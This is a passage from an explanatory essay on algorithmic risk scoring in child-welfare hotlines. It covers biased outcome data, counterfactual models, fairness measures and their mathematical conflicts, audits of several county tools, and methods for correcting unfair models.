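Keddell (2026), in *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare*, reports critics' argument that scores based on past data entrench social biases. Using earlier reports to predict risk is one way this could happen. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) confirms that the tool counts earlier reports whether or not an investigator substantiated them, because both kinds help to predict removal. Deletion limits this effect somewhat, since under the state rules it describes, an unfounded report is erased after one year and 120 days and the tool can no longer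 use it. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that a 2018 change in the law lets counties keep records that the state has erased.

The developers' choice to predict removal weakens step 5, because the people who seek and order removals never see the score. Other places show the score later in the process. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors received a risk score with the case records, foster-care placements rose among the children with the highest predicted risk. Those placements may well have been justified, because later maltreatment referrals fell and there was no sign that racial disparities had widened. Even so, anyone who refits a model to Northampton's removals will be using data affected by the score.

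### Predicting what happens without an investigation

A feedback loop can also make families in danger look safe. Imagine 100 families with similar records. The agency investigates 80 of them and arranges help, and callers report 8 of those families again within six months. It closes the other 20 referrals, and callers report 10 of those families again. A standard model would estimate the risk as the overall re-referral rate, 18%, but the rate without an investigation is 50%. A screener who closes a similar referral because 18% seems low would be withholding the kind of help that kept the overall rate down.

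Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose predicting the second figure, the risk if the agency does not step in. They call this a counterfactual model, because for investigated families nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Fitting one is simple: use only the closed referrals. Testing it on all referrals is harder, because for investigated families the outcome has to be estimated. For each past referral they calculate

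*s* + (1 − *T*) / (1 − *π*) × (*Y* − *s*)

Here *s* is the predicted chance of re-referral if the agency closes the case, *T* is 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if not, *π* is the estimated chance that it would investigate a case like this one, and *Y* is 1 if a re-referral followed and 0 if not. For an investigated case, the second term is zero, so the estimate is *s*. For a closed case, the second term corrects the prediction using its error. If screeners closed only a quarter of such cases, the error counts four times, because each closed case also represents three similar ones that they investigated. The method is called doubly robust because its averages are reliable if either *s* or *π* comes from a sound model.

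Coston and colleagues applied this to more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, with re-referral within six months as the outcome. The standard model looked better when they compared predictions with recorded outcomes in the usual way. When they used doubly robust estimates instead, the counterfactual model was better and the standard model underestimated risk.

They then checked both models against foster care placement, which neither had been fitted to predict. If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, roughly the actual rate, the counterfactual model's selection would have included 73% of the cases in which a child was later placed. The standard model would have left nearly half of those cases uninvestigated. Among cases that were investigated, the standard model did slightly worse than chance at ranking those that led to placement above those that did not.

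The usual tests can mislead about fairness too. When tested on recorded outcomes, the counterfactual model appeared to treat Black and White families differently. Coston and colleagues attribute this to the agency investigating Black families more often, which lowered their re-referrals. The difference disappeared on the doubly robust estimates. They also used simulated data to try a standard fairness correction on two groups with equal underlying risk, one of which received help more often. Before the correction, both groups had a 50% rate on a version of the false negative rate that measures how far a model underrates cases that do end badly. Afterwards, the rate was 58% in the group that received more help and 64% in the other, so the correction added to the disadvantage of the group already getting less help.

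The method depends on the records including everything that influenced both the screening decision and the family's later risk. Coston and colleagues say that nobody can test this assumption, though they think it may be reasonable because their data included the type of allegation and the screener's ratings of risk and danger.

Removal also could not be used as the outcome, because the county mostly observes it after an investigation, so re-referral was used instead, although the county had come to distrust it. The Allegheny tool predicts removal *if the county investigates*. It could therefore give a low score to a family that an investigation would help enough to prevent a removal, even though the agency would want to reach that family.

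### Equal harm, unequal removals

Counterfactual methods correct for the effect of the agency's decisions on families, but they don't help when the recorded outcome means different things in different groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 referrals, with one child per referral, and the same number of seriously harmed children. The agency is equally good at finding harmed children in both groups, but it removes unharmed children more readily in group B.

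| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Children seriously harmed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmed children removed | 60 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Unharmed children removed | 18 (2% of 900) | 54 (6% of 900) |
| Recorded removals | 78 | 114 |

A model that predicts removal accurately will assign an average risk of 7.8% to group A and 11.4% to group B. It will rate group B as 46% riskier, although the rate of harm is 10% in both groups.

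Chouldechova and colleagues suggest an "oracle test", in which one imagines a tool that predicts the outcome perfectly and asks what concerns remain. Here the oracle would flag exactly the children whom the agency goes on to remove, 78 in group A and 114 in group B. It makes no errors in predicting removals, so it passes any comparison of error rates based on them. But when its flags are compared with actual harm, it flags 2% of unharmed children in group A and 6% in group B. About 77% of the children it flags in group A have suffered harm, compared with 53% in group B.

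No other test based on removals would do better. A second agency might treat both groups alike, removing 60% of harmed children and 2% of unharmed ones. If about 162 children in group B had suffered harm instead of 100, this agency would also remove 114 children from that group (97 harmed and 17 unharmed). If they were the same 114 children, with the same scores, the two agencies' databases would be identical, and any statistic computed from group, score and removal would have the same value for both. No such statistic could therefore show which agency is biased and which is responding to a real difference in harm. The share of children flagged would differ between the groups, but the gap would be the same for both agencies.

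The numbers are invented, but the Michigan research described earlier found a disparity of this kind in foster-care placements. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who treat removal as evidence of severe maltreatment, concede in a note that removal decisions may be mistaken or biased. They argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed the error rate, so comparisons over time are still informative. This argument is reasonable for a before-and-after study, but it does not address whether a score means the same thing for two groups.

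Finding the bias requires evidence from outside the agency. The developers linked 82,211 child records to data from the children's hospital that most local families use. They then compared children whose referrals the second version of the tool would flag as high-risk with the other children. The figures are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and larger numbers mean the event was more likely after a high-risk referral.

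| Hospital visit after the referral | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury classed as abusive | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

High scores go with more injuries in both groups, so the tool is not just predicting what caseworkers will do. But the link between score and injury is weaker for Black children in every row. Removing unharmed Black children too often would produce this pattern, as it would for group B in the example, but so could other things, such as different patterns of hospital use. Hospital records also depend on judgement. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that doctors are more likely to report possible abuse when a child is Black and to overlook it when a child is White.

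The cancer row was meant as a check, since maltreatment does not cause cancer and a risk score should not predict it. The methodology report concludes that there was no strong correlation, which is true for all children together. But for non-Black children, the odds ratio is statistically significant and slightly higher than the one for abusive injury. This may be chance, as cancer is rare. High-scoring families could also differ in how they use the hospital, in which case some of the link between scores and injuries is unrelated to maltreatment.

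### Which families the records cover

The county's data system links 21 sources, including child protection, jail bookings, and publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction. For the second version of the tool, the developers began with 451 items about each child, the family and the alleged perpetrator. They narrowed these to 126 using LASSO, a fitting procedure that discards items that add little to the prediction.

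Poor families appear in these sources more often because they rely more on public services. A father who sees a private therapist about his drinking does not appear in the county's treatment data, but one who attends a publicly funded clinic does. When data for an item are missing, the tool generally sets the item to zero, although many categories also have a marker for missing data. The private patient would therefore probably look like someone who never needed treatment. If the county has no information about anyone on a referral beyond facts such as age, gender and address, it does not generate a score.

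Chouldechova and colleagues recognise that the tool could flag families as high-risk, and expose them to more investigations, because they are "poor and on welfare". They tested the model for bias by poverty status and found no strong sign of it. But they checked its predictions against removals, so if caseworkers are too quick to remove poor children, the test would have missed that bias for the reason shown above.

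The first version of the tool used records of cash benefits and food assistance. The developers removed them from the second version because the data had changed and no longer matched the data used to build the model, not out of concern for fairness. The tool's 126 items still reflect poverty in other ways. They include whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth, whether private insurance did, and whether the local poverty rate is above 30%. The published list omits the weights, which the county supplies on request, so it does not show how much any item raises or lowers a score.

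Information about disability reaches the tool mainly through treatment records. The first version used psychiatric diagnoses, but most of these were also dropped when the county's categories changed. The second version kept only whether each person had ever received a publicly funded behavioural health service and how long ago. The developers planned to restore more detail, including the type and severity of service. A treatment record is an ambiguous sign of danger, since a parent who gets help for depression may be safer to live with than a depressed parent who does not. A civil-liberties audit and a Justice Department inquiry have both examined how the tool affects disabled parents.

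An agency can choose to use fewer sources of data. The trial model for California, for example, used only child protection records. This avoids judging parents by their medical or jail history, but it gives more weight to past referrals, and so to whatever led people to make them.

### Why leaving out race does not remove it

Allegheny County says it left race out of the tool because including it did not improve accuracy. The county acknowledges that other items, such as criminal history, correlate with race, possibly because of institutional bias. It therefore recommends continued monitoring for racial disparities.

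A family's neighbourhood can help a model predict removal even when it makes no difference to the chance of removal within either of the two groups above. If 600 of the 1,000 families in group B live in a poor neighbourhood, but only 200 of the 1,000 in group A do, the removal rate there is (600 × 11.4% + 200 × 7.8%) / 800, or 10.5%, compared with 9.0% elsewhere. A model that uses only the neighbourhood then gives group B an average score of 9.9% and group A an average of 9.3%, which reproduces a sixth of the gap in removals without any information about group membership. It also scores group A families in the poor neighbourhood too high, at 10.5% when their removal rate is 7.8%.

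With many such items, a model can recover much more of the gap. If the other items already contain most of the information race would add, adding race will barely improve accuracy, which is consistent with what the county found.

Some researchers propose a stricter test, in which a tool must give a person the same score it would have given had that person belonged to another group. Coston and colleagues object with the example of a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Scoring her as if she had always been a boy could deny her a tutor. They think the same reasoning applies to child welfare. This holds if an investigation helps a family the way a tutor helps a student, which many families would dispute.

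### When caseworkers' impressions become data

Many tools use ratings that caseworkers enter themselves, which bring in the worker's opinion of the family more directly than administrative records do. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) studies one of the best-known sets of ratings, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM). More than 30 states have adopted WARM, and some agencies have built its items into newer algorithms.

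A re-analysis of 2,000 cases from Washington State compared caseworkers' WARM ratings with the same workers' written notes, which earlier researchers had converted into numerical codes. Where the notes described an unsafe home, the WARM ratings showed no risk on that item in 31.5% of cases. The figure was 27% for economic hardship and 25% for medical evidence of sexual abuse. Conversely, the WARM ratings showed at least a moderate risk for 45% of children whose notes indicated no problem with self-protection.

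Nobody knows which source was right, so these figures are not error rates. Saxena and colleagues suggest, for example, that a worker might rate a case of sexual abuse as high-risk in WARM but write in the notes that there is no continuing danger, because the main caregiver has protected the child. A model built on the ratings alone would not account for the caregiver's action.

They also fitted a model like one an agency might build, using the separate ratings to predict the overall risk rating. The rating of the main caregiver's cooperation with the agency had the highest odds ratio, with each step towards worse cooperation multiplying the odds of a higher overall risk rating by about 1.5. The caregiver's stress was another leading predictor. Workers who rated a parent as uncooperative also tended to rate that parent poorly on nurturance, parenting skills and protecting the child.

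Cooperation depends on the worker as well as the parent. A worker who listens and keeps appointments will probably meet less resistance, but WARM records the result as a fact about the parent, who has no say in the rating. The study shows that a worker's judgements about a family are consistent with each other, and that a model fitted to them would reproduce that pattern as if it measured risk. It does not show whether uncooperative parents are more dangerous, because the overall rating also came from caseworkers. The Allegheny tool has no item for cooperation, but it counts earlier substantiated allegations and opened cases, both of which began as a worker's judgement.

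### The developers' reply

In its FAQ, the county addresses whether the tool "just" predicts the decisions of the child welfare system. It answers that a judge decides on removal and that parents, children and the county all have lawyers, so the outcome is reasonably independent of county staff. Removal is also much more serious than a phone call, and harder to bring about out of spite.

This is a good reason to prefer removal to re-referral or substantiation, but it does not solve the problem of unequal removals. A judge can refuse a removal the county requests but cannot order one for a family the county never investigated. Courts could therefore reduce needless removals in one group while harm in another goes unnoticed. The Michigan disparity is also in actual foster care placements, so it persisted despite whatever review the courts there provided.

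Among the developers, Rittenhouse and colleagues say that the score uses only information that a screener could look up but might not have time to review or know how to interpret. Chouldechova and colleagues add that without a tool, a father's recent criminal record might decide one case and be ignored in the next, while a model at least gives it the same weight every time.

Screeners had access to these records before 2016, but they said they went mainly by age and allegation. If so, a parent's time in jail or in treatment influenced only some of their decisions, whereas the tool now uses it whenever it is on file.

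## Choosing a measure of fairness

Critics and developers of the Allegheny tool have used different fairness measures, which are statistics compared across groups to judge whether a tool treats them fairly. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, compared the shares of Black families and other families that the tool would flag for investigation, and warned that the tool could produce a racial gap. The developers mainly looked at whether Black and White children with the same score later entered foster care at the same rate. When groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, a tool that does well on one measure will usually do badly on another.

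### Six measures

Most fairness measures come from four counts. Suppose a tool flags some referrals for investigation, and two years later the county looks up which children entered foster care. Removal is an imperfect proxy for harm, but the counts treat it as the truth:

- **True positives (TP):** flagged cases in which a removal followed.
- **False positives (FP):** flagged cases in which no removal followed.
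- **False negatives (FN):** unflagged cases in which a removal followed.
- **True negatives (TN):** unflagged cases in which no removal followed.

| Measure | What has to be equal across groups | What it means for a family at the hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | At each score, removals / all cases with that score | A score of 18 goes with the same chance of removal whatever the family's race |
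| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | A flag goes with the same chance of removal whatever the family's race |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | Families with no removal ahead of them run the same risk of a flag |
| Equal false negative rates | FN / (FN + TP) | Children who will enter foster care run the same risk of going unflagged |
| Equal flag rates | (TP + FP) / all cases | A referral has the same chance of a flag whatever the family's race |
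| Individual fairness | No group comparison. For any two families *x* and *y*, the difference in their chances of a flag is at most *d*(*x*, *y*), a measure of how different they are | Families in similar circumstances have similar chances of a flag |

Calibration suits someone who understands justice as equal treatment. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains the problem with an uncalibrated score. If a score of 18 meant a 40% chance of removal in one racial group and a 20% chance in another, a screener who knew this would have a reason to treat families with the same score differently because of their race.

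Calibration alone, though, guarantees little. If 20% of the children in a group will enter foster care, a tool could score every child in it at 20% risk. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, and a county that investigated every child scored above 15% would investigate the whole group.

Predictive parity applies the same idea to the flag instead of the score, requiring that removal follow for the same share of flagged children in each group. It suits someone who thinks the state needs equally good grounds before it intrudes on any family. Calibrated scores can still fail this test. Suppose that in both groups, removal follows for 30% of children who score 18 and 50% of children who score 20. If 80% of flagged children in one group score 18 and the rest score 20, removal follows for 34% of them. If only 20% of flagged children in the other group score 18 and the rest score 20, removal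 follows for 46%.

Someone who cares about who is harmed and who benefits will look at the two error rates. The false positive rate shows who bears needless investigations, and the false negative rate shows who goes without protection. Researchers use "equalized odds" or "error rate balance" to mean that both rates are equal across groups. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021), the 12 parents and social workers interviewed slightly preferred equalized odds to equal flag rates and to leaving out attributes such as race.

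A test for equal flag rates does not use removal records, so biased removals cannot distort it. This appeals to people who distrust the records or want to repair the effects of past over-investigation. But the test does not restrict which families in each group the tool flags. A county could flag the White families with the most alarming records, flag the same share of Black families at random, and still pass. Black children in danger would then be less likely to get help than White children in danger.

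Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness*, partly because of this weakness. A tool gives each family a probability of each outcome, and the probabilities for two families can differ by no more than *d*, a measure of how different the families are. If *d* is 0.05 and one family has a 70% chance of investigation, the other must have a chance between 65% and 75%. This is close to fair procedure, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects it to Aristotle's "justice as consistency".

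A strict cut-off breaks the rule that similar families should be treated similarly, because two families with almost identical records can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. A lottery that gave every family the same chance of investigation would satisfy the rule even though it ignores risk, so Dwork and colleagues use the rule as a constraint and look for the most useful tool that meets it.

Choosing *d* is hard because it requires deciding, for example, whether a parent's jail sentence from eight years ago makes a family different from its neighbours, and by how much. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil-rights organisation propose it. When Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether pairs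 of cases deserved the same treatment, the participants showed little agreement.

The choice of *d* also affects how often a tool flags each group. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees nearly equal flag rates only if the groups are close under *d*, meaning that members of one group can be paired with members of the other who are, on average, similar to them. If *d* gives weight to past referrals, and people have reported Black families more often, a tool can be individually fair and still flag Black families at a much higher rate.

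### Why the measures conflict

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 referrals, with one child per referral, and that 10% of the children in group A and 20% in group B are later removed from their homes. In both groups, 40% of the children the tool flags are later removed, and the tool flags 60% of the children who are removed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100 | 200 |
| Flags | 150 | 300 |
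| Correct flags | 60 | 120 |
| False flags | 90 | 180 |
| Children with no removal | 900 | 800 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 22.5% |

The tool has predictive parity and equal false negative rates. But among families that will not have a child removed, those in group B are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A, because group B has twice as many false flags and fewer such families.

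This follows from the definitions. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its children for whom removal follows. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flags that are right, TPR (true positive rate) the share of removals that the tool flags, and FPR the false positive rate. TPR is 1 minus the false negative rate. Then:

1. A group of *N* children has *pN* removals, and the tool flags TPR × *pN* of them.
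2. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. If 40% of flags are right, that is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.
3. The number of false flags is therefore TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* children for whom no removal follows gives the false positive rate.

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate for group A is 0.1/0.9 × 0.6/0.4 × 0.6, or 10%. For group B it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.6/0.4 × 0.6, or 22.5%. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates have to differ.

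The county could bring group B's false positive rate down to 10%, which allows 80 false flags, but this would change either the share of flags that are right or the number of removals the tool catches. If the tool still caught 120 removals, 60% of its flags in group B would be right, a different share than in group A. If only 40% of its flags were right, it could catch just 53 of the 200 removals.

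Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the tool had predictive parity. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data, all from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Because these base rates were so far apart, ProPublica's finding and the company's reply could both be correct.

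Chouldechova showed that a tool with predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates if base rates differ between groups. The one exception is a tool whose flags are all correct, and no hotline tool comes close to that. Such a tool would have a false positive rate of zero in both groups and could miss the same share of cases in each.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without assuming any cut-off. They consider three conditions:

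- Scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people with a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration requires the average score in a group to equal its base rate, which is 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Let *x* be the average score in both groups for children who enter foster care, and *y* the average for the others. Then 0.1 = 0.1*x* + 0.9*y* in group A, and 0.2 = 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* in group B. Rearranging gives *y* = (1 − *x*)/9 and *y* = (1 − *x*)/4, which can both be true only if the tool predicts perfectly, with *x* equal to 1 and *y* equal to 0.

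Kleinberg and colleagues show that a tool can meet all three conditions even approximately only if its predictions are close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. The theorem also applies to human judgement, so a county that dropped its tool and returned to screeners' own estimates of risk would face the same conflict between the conditions.

The size of the conflict depends on the gap in base rates. If group B's base rate were 11% instead of 20%, its false positive rate would be 11.1%, compared with 10% in group A, and few people would object. So before a county argues over which measure to give up, it should find out how large the gap is and whether it reflects a real difference in harm.

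### What audits have found

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the first version of the Allegheny tool for calibration. The original tests had overstated its accuracy, partly because siblings from the same referral could appear in both the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it. The researchers therefore rebuilt a close copy and tested it on 14,417 child records, all from investigated referrals, that they had not used to fit it.

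The copy was poorly calibrated at both ends of the scale. Among children with the top score of 20, 50% of Black children and 30% of White children entered foster care within two years. A White child who scored 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child who scored 18. A newer model, a random forest, was better calibrated at low scores but still miscalibrated at high ones.

The developers interpret this as the tool overestimating the risk to White children. The same figures could also support the suspicion that caseworkers remove Black children too readily, and removal records cannot show which interpretation is correct. Recalibrating the tool would raise Black children's scores relative to White children's, so it would flag more Black families relative to White ones. This would improve the tool on the developers' measure but make it worse on the ACLU's.

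Chouldechova and colleagues also measured errors, using a cut-off that flagged roughly the top quarter of scores. The copy flagged 54% of the children who entered foster care and 20% of those who did not. About 13% of children on investigated referrals entered foster care within two years, so out of 1,000 such children the tool would correctly flag 70, miss 60 and flag 174 who did not enter foster care. Error rates differed considerably by race, and the false positive rate was significantly higher for mixed-race children.

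For the second version, the developers compared accuracy by race using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen child who enters foster care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who does not. Guessing would give 50%. The methodology report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives an AUC of 74.4% for Black children and 77.4% for others.

The developers also compared relative risk. Flagged Black children were 3.10 times as likely to enter foster care as unflagged Black children, and for other children the ratio was 3.20. The report takes the similarity as a sign that the model is not miscalibrated, but relative risk is a weak test of that. If 45% of flagged and 15% of unflagged children entered foster care in one group, and 30% and 10% did in another, the ratio would be 3 in both, even though flagged children in the first group would be much more likely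 to enter care than those in the second. The report acknowledges a slight difference of this kind, with scores for non-Black children somewhat too high.

Los Angeles County uses its model at a later stage. In a pilot that began in August 2021, the model ran on investigations that were already open and marked the riskiest 10% for "enhanced support", meaning closer attention from supervisors and earlier contact with community services. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022), in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, tested it on 69,403 child records. They do not report false positive rates, so the last column gives rates calculated with the formula above.

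| Group | Children who entered foster care within two years | Flagged children who did so | Share of those removals that the model flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 19.7% | 58.0% | 48.4% | 8.6% |
| White | 12.9% | 53.3% | 41.8% | 5.4% |
| Hispanic | 13.3% | 56.2% | 37.2% | 4.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8.0% | 67.7% | 38.4% | 1.6% |

Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues conclude that the model is well calibrated for the three largest groups, but they tested only predictive parity at one cut-off, which roughly holds for those groups. The Asian and Pacific Islander figure is based on only about 90 flagged records. As the formula predicts, the error rates are unequal. Among children who did not enter foster care, Black children were about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as White children and almost twice as likely as Hispanic children.

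The AUC would not have shown this. It was lowest for Black children, at 0.805 compared with 0.845 for White children, but the model identified a larger share of removals among Black children than in any other group.

### Children whom a model overlooks

For the Bridges Program in Orange County, California, the main concern is children who go unflagged, because their families lose an offer of help. *Identifying risk of child welfare involvement in Orange County births* (Prindle, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes how the programme screens newborns at seven of the county's largest birthing hospitals and connects high-risk families with home visits. Prindle and colleagues found that high-risk newborns whom the programme did not forward for outreach were 30% more likely than low-risk newborns to have a substantiated report of maltreatment by age five.

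Researchers compared the programme's pre-screening tool with a machine-learning model, using linked records for 132,216 children. The model cut the false negative rate by 58% and improved on the older tool in every subgroup they examined. But the gains were smaller for some families, including those whose mother was 26 or older, born outside the United States or privately insured. The false negative rate was significantly higher for children of foreign-born Hispanic mothers than for children of US-born Hispanic mothers or White mothers. An audit that treated Hispanic families as a single group could have missed this difference.

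A possible reason is that birth-record items predict maltreatment less well in these families than in most. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes how, in general, a model that cannot easily distinguish between the members of a group gives them less extreme scores, so few of them reach a cut-off at the top of the scale.

A similar concern applies to a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children each month. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports results from an audit that the system's sponsors never published. The model flagged citizen children at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. Because the system is meant to find children who need support, this gap may be unfair to foreign children, though it would look unfair to citizens if a flag only brought unwanted attention. Many migrant children lack a national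 identification number and probably have thinner records.

Comparing false negative rates might not reveal this problem. The model predicts entry into programmes that separate children from their families, so if the agency never learns that a migrant child is being mistreated, that child does not count as a false negative.

The same audit shows that a single measure can mislead when the outcome is rare. The model's AUC was high, at 0.94, but at the working cut-off it missed 27% of the children who were later separated from their families. About 3 in every 1,000 children are separated, and the system flags the top 5% of scores. It therefore flags 50 of every 1,000 children, and only about 2 of those flags are correct. The false positive rate is still only about 5%, because almost all of the children were not later separated. A county that reported only that rate would make the tool look far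 more precise than it is.

### Which error is worse

The right measure depends on what a flag does to a family. Chouldechova distinguishes tools whose high scores bring a penalty from those whose high scores bring a benefit. When a high score brings a penalty, a gap in false positive rates produces a gap in undeserved harm. If a needless investigation does *h* units of harm, families with no later removal bear an average of 0.1*h* in group A and 0.225*h* in group B. The false negative rate matters more when a high score brings a benefit, because it measures the share of families needing help who did not get it.

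Which Los Angeles families fare worst under the model depends on whether enhanced support mainly means more scrutiny or useful help. If it mainly means scrutiny, Black families are worst off because they have the highest false positive rate. If it mainly means help, Hispanic families are worst off because the model misses 63% of the Hispanic children who go on to enter foster care, compared with 52% of the Black children. The county intends the flag as help, but determining whether families experience it that way requires evidence beyond any fairness measure.

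At a hotline, a flag can bring a family help, but it can also bring an investigation they did not ask for. Equal false positive rates therefore matter more there than in a programme like Bridges, which makes an offer that families can decline. But false negatives matter too, because a child the tool misses can be permanently harmed or die.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an investigation can be justified even when no removal follows, so some of the 174 false flags in the Allegheny example were probably justified. The false positive rate therefore overestimates needless investigations, and it may do so more for one group than for another.

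Suppose a county agreed that missing a child is *r* times as bad as investigating needlessly. It would do the least harm by investigating whenever the chance of removal was above 1/(1 + *r*). For criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates of *r* from 2.6 to more than 15. Those values would put the cut-off between about 28% and 6%, so even people who agree that a missed case is worse could disagree about whether to investigate a large share of referrals.

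If *r* is the same for every group, this reasoning favours calibrated scores with one cut-off for everyone, and the county would have to accept any resulting gap in false positive rates. This is the best argument for the developers' emphasis on calibration. It fails if an investigation does more harm to one group than to another, for example because Black parents have more reason to fear losing their children. A single cut-off would then not do the least harm, and checking calibration would not reveal this.

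A county can also equalise rates without helping anyone. In the example, it could equalise false positive rates by investigating about 112 more families in group A for no reason. The false negative rate is 40% in both groups, but the tool misses 40 children in group A and 80 in group B. Anyone judging a tool needs these counts as well as the rates.

A more accurate model can reduce both errors, so they do not always trade off. The most accurate model that Chouldechova and colleagues tested on the Allegheny records caught 61% of removals, compared with 54% for the copy of the original tool, and its false positive rate was slightly lower, at 19%. Something similar may be possible in practice. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which giving workers access to a risk score reduced both injuries to children and investigations of lower-risk Black children.

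## Correcting a model that fails its fairness test

An agency that finds unequal error rates in its model can either report them and leave the model as it is, or change it. Purdy and Glass (2020), in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, wrote that child-welfare agencies outside Oregon either ignored the problem or audited their tools without correcting them. Both authors worked for Oregon's Department of Human Services, which in 2018 began using a hotline tool with a built-in correction for race and dropped the tool in 2022.

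An agency can correct the model by adjusting the data before fitting, the fitting procedure, or the scores afterwards. If groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, each method reduces calibration somewhat, but the loss in overall accuracy is often small. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested this trade-off in real public-policy settings and found that they could make models substantially fairer without losing accuracy.

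### Reweighting the data

Suppose 10% of 1,000 referrals in group A and 20% of 1,000 in group B lead to a child's removal, for an overall rate of 15%. A builder who thinks biased decisions caused the difference can weight the past cases so that both groups have a removal rate of 15%. Each removal then counts as 1.5 cases in group A (15/10) and 0.75 in group B (15/20), while each of the other cases counts as 0.94 in group A and 1.06 in group B. The builder then fits the model as usual, and the hotline doesn't need to know anyone's race to use it.

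These weights make a missed removal in group B count half as much as one in group A. If other items predict group membership, the model's average score will move towards 15% in both groups. Its scores will then be too low for group B and too high for group A, compared with recorded removals.

Purdy and Glass rejected this kind of rebalancing because it trades missed cases against false alarms at a different rate in each group, which works against equal error rates. They also considered using regressions to remove racial information from all the other items, but thought it unrealistic to anticipate all the ways their model's more than 500 items might interact.

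### Adding a constraint during training

Developers can instead penalize a model for unfairness during training. Barmomanesh (2025) tried this in *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, a doctoral thesis at Auckland University of Technology, using New Zealand child-protection files linked to data on benefits, criminal sentencing and mental health services, and to the census. The model predicted whether a child reported to the agency would have a recorded care and protection concern within four years. It used ethnicity as a predictor.

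Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise a measure of prediction error, *L*. Barmomanesh minimised

*L* + 0.03 × *C*₁² + 0.06 × (*C*₂² + *C*₃²)

Here *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ measure how far the ratio between Māori and other children is from its target for flag rates, false positive rates and true positive rates, respectively. The target was the "80% rule" from anti-discrimination practice, under which the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. Barmomanesh tried many combinations of the two multipliers to find a good balance between fairness and accuracy.

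The thesis reports these results for 16,233 children whose records Barmomanesh held out from model fitting. The false negative rates are one minus the published true positive rates.

| | Māori, before | Māori, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 77.1% | 69.0% | 48.2% | 58.6% |
| False positive rate | 62.0% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 43.0% |
| False negative rate | 14.3% | 21.0% | 36.1% | 26.3% |
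| Flagged children with a later concern | 70.8% | 72.9% | 67.7% | 64.1% |

The gap in false positive rates fell from 30 points to 9, while overall accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 66.8%. On 53,997 children from the following year, the model still narrowly met the 80% rule, and its accuracy was 65.4%.

Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from wrongly flagging more non-Māori children. The published rates imply that, out of every 1,000 Māori children, the constrained model wrongly flagged about 38 fewer but missed about 43 more. Calibration by ethnicity also got worse, and the last row of the table shows that the gap between the two groups in how often flags were right grew from 3 points to 9.

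Barmomanesh also compared the constrained model with the agency's decisions, which were 60% accurate by the same measure. The model flagged 64% of children, while staff had referred 53% for further action, so part of the model's advantage in finding later concerns came from flagging more children.

### Oregon's separate cut-offs

Oregon adjusted its model's scores after fitting, without changing the data or the fitting procedure. Its Safety at Screening Tool was based on Allegheny County's tool. According to a November 2019 Oregon DHS report, screeners sent 51% of 85,974 reports to investigation in 2018, up from 43% of 67,466 in 2012. The department wanted to reduce needless investigations without automating past bias.

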